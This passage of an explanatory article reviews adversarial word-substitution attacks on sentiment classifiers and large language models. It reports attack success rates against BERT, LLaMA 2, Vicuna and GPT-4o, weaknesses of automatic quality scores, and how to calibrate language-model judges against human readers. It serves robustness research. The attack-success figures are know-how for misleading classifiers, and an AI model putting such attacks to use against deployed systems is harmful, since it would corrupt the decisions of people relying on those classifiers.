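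AdvGLUE shows that classifiers make real errors on texts whose labels annotators have confirmed. On its SST-2 test set, BERT labelled 33.0% of the sentences correctly, compared with 93.2% on ordinary ones. BERT's score is low partly because its errors were used to select the examples. But ALBERT, which wasn't used in the selection, also scored only 66.8%, down from 95.2%. About half of this test set comes from the five attacks in the table. The rest consists of rewritten sentences, added distractions and examples based on handwritten templates, so not all of these errors are due to word substitution.

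### Training on altered reviews

Researchers also train classifiers on adversarial examples, hoping the classifiers will learn not to repeat their errors. But if an attack has reversed a review's sentiment, the label it kept from the original review is wrong, and the classifier learns a mistake. Removing such reviews should make the training more useful.

Morris and colleagues tested this on Rotten Tomatoes. From 9,595 training snippets, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter attack produced 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the original training data and trained BERT five times on each version, with a different random starting point each time.

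Accuracy fell slightly after training on TextFooler's examples and rose slightly after training on the stricter attack's. When Morris and colleagues attacked the new classifiers on 1,000 test snippets, they found no significant change in robustness from either set. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from such training, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. Morris and colleagues' own results varied a lot between training runs, so they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one classifier on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance.

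The experiment doesn't show whether cleaner examples are better for training, because one set was nine times the size of the other. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have separated the effect of quality from the effect of quantity. Wrong labels may also have been too rare to matter much. If TextFooler reverses the sentiment of about 4% of short reviews, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest, its set contained roughly 300 wrong labels.

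Hauser and colleagues had mixed results with far more data. After they trained BERT with 179,335 TextFooler examples from Yelp, TextFooler succeeded on 95.1% of test reviews, up from 90.5%. On news articles, the same method lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 56.2%. Replacing words with random neighbours during training, without running an attack, lowered the rate on Yelp to 29.8%.

### Attacks on large language models

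Most of the results so far come from BERT and similar classifiers. Recent attacks also target large language models, which can label a review's sentiment from a plain-language instruction. *LBA* includes three of these models, and its results for them are comparable with those for BERT under the same limits of 50 queries for a Rotten Tomatoes snippet and 200 for a Yelp review.

| Classifier | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes | Words replaced by LBA | Attack success, Yelp | Words replaced by LBA |
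|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

These rates count every attack that fooled the model, including any that changed the review's sentiment. The ten volunteers in *LBA* labelled only texts that had fooled BERT. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) attacks GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on SST-5, a version of the film-review data with five sentiment levels, and reports automatic similarity scores. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which readers labelled reviews that had fooled a large language model, although a less prominent one may exist.

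If the volunteers' match rate of 70.4% for LBA's Rotten Tomatoes texts also held for attacks on GPT-4o, the valid success rate against GPT-4o on that dataset would be about 50%. The actual rate could well be lower, because real changes of sentiment tend to make up more of the successes against a more accurate classifier. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered snippets correctly in *LBA*, compared with 86.0% for BERT in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The models in these tests are no longer new, and this problem should get worse as classifiers improve.

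## Whether software can replace human readers in the check

Software can't yet replace human readers, but it can reduce the number of texts they need to judge. Automatic similarity and fluency scores don't measure sentiment. A language model can label a review's sentiment, but its mistakes can shift the estimated match rate by ten points or more. Correcting for those mistakes requires readers to label a sample of the altered texts too.

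### What the automatic scores measure

Xu and colleagues scored altered reviews with three measures typical of papers on attacks. The first, BLEU, comes from machine translation and measures word overlap. It calculates the shares of the altered text's single words and its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the original, then combines them into one score of up to 100. The second is sentence similarity, calculated with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

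The third score measures fluency by how probable a text is according to a language model. Longer texts are less probable simply because they have more words, so Xu and colleagues adjust the probability $P(s)$ of a text $s$ for its length $|s|$:

$$\text{acceptability}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{0.8}}.$$

The fluency score is the altered text's acceptability minus the original's, so a negative score means that the attack made the text less fluent.

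An invented sentence shows how little BLEU has to do with sentiment: "The waiter recommended the grilled fish and it was good."

| Change | Sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "good" to "great" | same | 88 |
| "good" to "bad" | reversed | 88 |
| "grilled" to "barbecued" | same | 66 |

BLEU depends only on which positions changed, as long as the new words don't occur elsewhere in the original. A change in the middle of a sentence breaks up more runs of words than one at the end, so the harmless "barbecued" scores worse than the reversal. Replacing one word in the middle of a 200-word review would leave BLEU at about 99, whatever the new word was.

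The other two scores can also miss a change in sentiment. Replacing "good" with "bad" should hardly change the fluency score, because "it was bad" is about as ordinary a phrase as "it was good". Sentence similarity is no better at separating antonyms from synonyms, as explained earlier. Chiang and Lee call the automatic constraints on meaning and grammar "highly insufficient" for detecting invalid adversarial examples.

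### How the scores compare with readers' answers

Xu and colleagues compared the scores with crowdworkers' answers for TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. Sentence similarity generally matched readers' judgments of which attacks produced good paraphrases, and the fluency score matched their judgments of naturalness. BLEU did worse, giving HotFlip's texts 92.6 at the weaker setting although readers found them poor paraphrases. These comparisons use averages for three attacks, so they are weak evidence that any score could identify a single bad text.

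Xu and colleagues offer no automatic score for label preservation because they consider it "inherently a human decision". Their results support this. From the weaker to the stronger setting, HotFlip's BLEU score fell from 92.6 to 80.0, its sentence similarity from 66.5 to 38.1, and its fluency score from −3.7 to −7.8. Yet readers' agreement with the original sentiment rose, as mentioned earlier, though perhaps by chance, while someone relying on the scores would have expected it to fall.

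Fluency scores can also fail completely. An attack called DeepFool turned reviews into incoherent text with a BLEU score of 2.9, yet this text scored slightly better for fluency than the originals. Xu and colleagues had first tried a version of BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated another attack's incoherent output as very acceptable.

A high score means even less if the attack used the same score during its search. TextFooler rejects candidates with low similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, so it has an advantage when researchers measure similarity with that encoder. *LBA* has this problem with all four of its main quality measures, because its own attack searches for texts with high sentence similarity, few replaced words, few new grammar errors and a high probability under the language model GPT-2.

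### GPT-4o and ten volunteers

*LBA* also used GPT-4o as a judge to label the sentiment of altered texts in place of a human reader. The table compares its match rates with those of the paper's ten volunteers.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes, GPT-4o | Rotten Tomatoes, volunteers | IMDb, GPT-4o | IMDb, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
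| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Unaltered texts | 91.5% | | 93.3% | |

The rates differ by only 1.9 points on average, but this is limited evidence for trusting the judge because GPT-4o and the volunteers labelled different texts. The attacks were limited to 50 queries per Rotten Tomatoes snippet and 400 per IMDb review for GPT-4o's texts, and to 100 and 700 for the volunteers' texts. Attacks with more queries replaced fewer words, so the volunteers' texts were probably easier to label. The volunteers also saw only 50 texts for each combination of attack and dataset, so a rate of 66% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

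The judge and the readers could match the original labels equally often on the same texts and still disagree about many of them. If each matches the original label on 66 of 100 texts, they could disagree on as many as 68.

When also asked whether it fully understood each text, GPT-4o answered yes for only 28–38% of the altered Rotten Tomatoes snippets, although its labels matched the original for 61–66%. Some of those matches may therefore be guesses, as can happen when human readers must choose between two labels.

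### Two judges tested against human labels

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) compared the judgments of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, with human labels for the same texts. The texts came from CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that crowdworkers had edited to change the sentiment about one aspect, such as the food. Five other workers had labelled the sentiment about food and service in each version. The models compared 529 pairs of original and edited reviews without being told which review was edited.

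The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of the workers 92% of the time on whether the sentiment about an aspect had changed. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other four 90–91% of the time, so the model did about as well as a person. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority only 77–84% of the time, mostly because it reported changes that the workers had not seen.

Klein accepted an edit only if both judges found that:

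- the sentiment about the intended aspect had changed;
- the sentiment about the other aspect had stayed the same;
- nothing else important had changed in meaning;
- the text had not become less fluent.

This rule rejected 84% of the edits that had failed according to the workers, but kept only half of the correct ones. Of the edits it accepted, 94% were correct.

Asking only about sentiment would have kept many more correct edits. Klein also had the judges compare CEBaB reviews with versions in which synonyms replaced neutral words. Qwen3-32B rated the sentiment about service as unchanged in 91% of these pairs but accepted only 46% under the full rule, often rejecting pairs for a loss of fluency. An awkward review can still have a clear sentiment, so we can't infer from the 50% loss of correct edits how many perturbed reviews a judge would wrongly reject on sentiment alone.

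The 84% doesn't apply to attacks either. A CEBaB edit fails if the sentiment doesn't change when it should, whereas a word-level attack fails to preserve the label if the sentiment changes when it shouldn't. A smaller test by Klein is closer to the attack case. A language model reversed the opinion in two sets of 50 Amazon reviews. The judges were gpt-oss-120b and a different Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B, and both accepted the result for only 6% of reviews in one set and 8% in the other. In most of the reversals they missed, the new phrase changed only one aspect of a mixed review. However, the judges saw both versions of each review, which makes a reversal easier to notice.

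The 94% depends on the share of edits that were correct to begin with, which was 83%. If only half had been correct, the same rule would have accepted a set that was about 76% correct. An attack such as BAE, which often reverses the sentiment of short reviews, could leave many bad texts in the accepted set.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, each checked the same 100 Amazon edits that gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B had accepted, and agreed with each other on only 73% of them. Depending on the model, they judged 12–22% of the edits that added or removed a negation to be wrong, for example because "not ordinary" is weaker praise than "one-of-a-kind".

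### A judge is also a classifier

A language model that labels a review's sentiment does the same task as the classifier under attack, so it may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the target classifier itself is the judge, the match rate for successful attacks would be zero even if readers saw the original sentiment in every text, because each of those attacks changed the classifier's prediction.

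A different model will repeat only some of these errors. In *Adversarial GLUE*, an average of 38.5% of the SST-2 examples that fooled one classifier also changed the predictions of the other two. Some of those examples had really changed sentiment, so the share of repeated errors was lower, though probably not zero. The risk also varies by attack. Xu and colleagues found that TextFooler's texts, made to fool smaller networks, fooled BERT less often than TYC's did.

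When the judge makes the same mistake as the target, the estimated match rate is too low. For example, if readers still see a review as negative but both the target and the judge label it positive, the judge rejects a valid adversarial example, and the target looks more reliable than it is. A judge can also miss a real change of sentiment, which makes the match rate too high. Finding out which error is more common requires human labels.

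*LBA* shows why a capable model isn't automatically a safe judge. GPT-4o judged texts that had fooled BERT, but an attack using the same kind of substitution changed GPT-4o's own predictions on 71.7% of Rotten Tomatoes snippets. (The paper identifies the attacked model as a GPT-4o mini variant, so the judge may have been a different version.) GPT-4o may have labelled most of the texts it judged correctly, because they were made to fool BERT, but some could have misled it too.

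Software that judges ordinary text accurately may still misjudge text changed to mislead a classifier. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini and one person checked whether generated texts kept their intended sentiment. The person approved all 80 items, and GPT-4o mini approved 97.5% of one set of 40 and 92.5% of another. These were clean sentences that no one had selected for misleading a classifier.

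In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had language models edit texts to change their labels, then tested which of 15 judge models came closest to the judgments of 90 native English speakers. Across film reviews, news and sentence pairs, the best judges came from a different model family than the editing model and had no extra training on the dataset. BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the dataset often did badly as judges, despite their high accuracy on ordinary texts.

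That advice is less clear for film reviews alone. On SST-2, BERT and RoBERTa were never the furthest from the readers in the ten comparisons. Nearly all the judges found too many changed labels. In nine comparisons, every judge's rate was 12 to 43 points above the readers'. (The paper describes the subtraction the other way round, but that would put some judges' rates above 100%.) Readers labelled only 45 texts per comparison, so some of the gap could be chance, but the direction is consistent. A likely reason for the gap is that the edits changed some of the opinions in a review and left others intact, as many word-level attacks do.

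Even the best judges in *Truth or Twist?* were off by an average of 22.78 points across the three tasks, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people still need to be involved.

Adding a second automatic check helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether small changes to a text preserved its meaning. The model's judgments correlated at 0.57 with a sentence-similarity score, so Tran considered that score largely redundant. The word-level changes included typos and dropped words as well as synonyms, and the model judged that 74% of them preserved the meaning. Without human labels, we can't tell how accurate that figure is.

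### Calibrating a judge against readers

A judge is most useful alongside readers. The following procedure measures its errors on the texts it has to judge:

1. Choose a judge unrelated to the target classifier. Show it each successful perturbed review without the original, and give it the same question and answer options as the readers.
2. Draw a random sample of these reviews and have several readers label each one.
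3. On this sample, calculate how often the judge is right about reviews that kept their sentiment, and how often it is right about those that didn't.
4. Report both rates and use them to correct the judge's match rate.
5. Ask readers about the other reviews for which the judge's label differs from the original one.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample labelled by people and by an LLM judge. The method assumes that the people agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. For reviews, that rule also has to cover texts without a clear sentiment.

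Overall agreement between the judge and readers isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the judge's errors cancel out or bias its totals. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts, but it called 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless. After accounting for the few texts it failed to label, its count of hateful texts was too high by about 450, which is nearly 6% of the collection.

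The Alternative Annotator Test, a formal test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, has a similar limitation. It checks whether the model agrees with the other annotators about as well as each person does. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applies it with three people labelling 50 items per task and an allowance of 0.15 in the model's favour. A model could pass and still make the same mistake on every review of a certain kind, whereas different readers' mistakes partly cancel out.

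### A worked example with 1,000 texts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack produces 1,000 successful perturbed reviews and readers would see the original sentiment in 700 of them. The software judge correctly classifies 80% of those 700 and 90% of the 300 that lost their original sentiment.

| | Readers: sentiment kept | Readers: sentiment not kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: sentiment kept** | 560 | 30 | 590 |
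| **Judge: sentiment not kept** | 140 | 270 | 410 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The judge reports a match rate of 59%, which is 11 points too low. To correct it, let $p$ be the judge's match rate, $q_1$ its accuracy on reviews that kept their sentiment, and $q_0$ its accuracy on those that didn't. The general Rogan–Gladen formula, as given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, is

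$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1} = \frac{0.59+0.90-1}{0.90+0.80-1} = \frac{0.49}{0.70} = 70\%.$$

This is the match rate that readers would have given, so it still needs a baseline from unaltered reviews.

In practice, researchers have to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the sample. Suppose that readers label 200 of the reviews and see the original sentiment in 140, and that the judge is right about 112 of these and 54 of the other 60. If $p$ comes from the remaining 800 reviews, the corrected rate is again 70%, with a margin of error of about nine points. The readers' 200 labels alone would also give 70%, but with a margin of about six points. The formula has a wider margin because it uses the readers' labels only to measure the judge's errors.

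A better estimate uses the readers' labels in the sample to correct the judge's labels on the full set. In the sample, the judge labeled 118 reviews as keeping their sentiment, and readers agreed on 112 of them, or 95%. It labeled the other 82 as losing it, but readers still saw the original sentiment in 28, or 34%. In the full set, the judge labeled 590 reviews as kept and 410 as lost, so the estimate is 95% of 590 plus 34% of 410, or 700 reviews. The margin is now about five points. Readers alone would have to label about 300 reviews to match that, so the judge saves them about 100 in this example.

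The judge's error rates must be measured on reviews altered by the attack being evaluated. If researchers measured them on unaltered reviews and found the judge 95% accurate on both kinds of sentiment, the formula would raise the estimate only from 59% to 60%. Using error rates from another attack can be just as misleading. Suppose a second attack also has a true match rate of 70%, and the judge is 90% accurate on both kinds of text from it. The uncorrected estimate would be 66%, and correcting it with the first attack's error rates would give 80%.

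Fiedler shows that a weak judge makes this worse because the denominator is smaller. If the denominator were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same mistake in $q_1$ would shift the estimate by 23 points instead of 10.

If readers checked the 410 reviews that the judge rejected, they would recover 140 valid adversarial examples. This matters most to someone building a test set, because those examples may include the texts that mislead both the judge and the target. Readers would still need to check a random sample of the other 590, since 30 of them no longer have their original sentiment.
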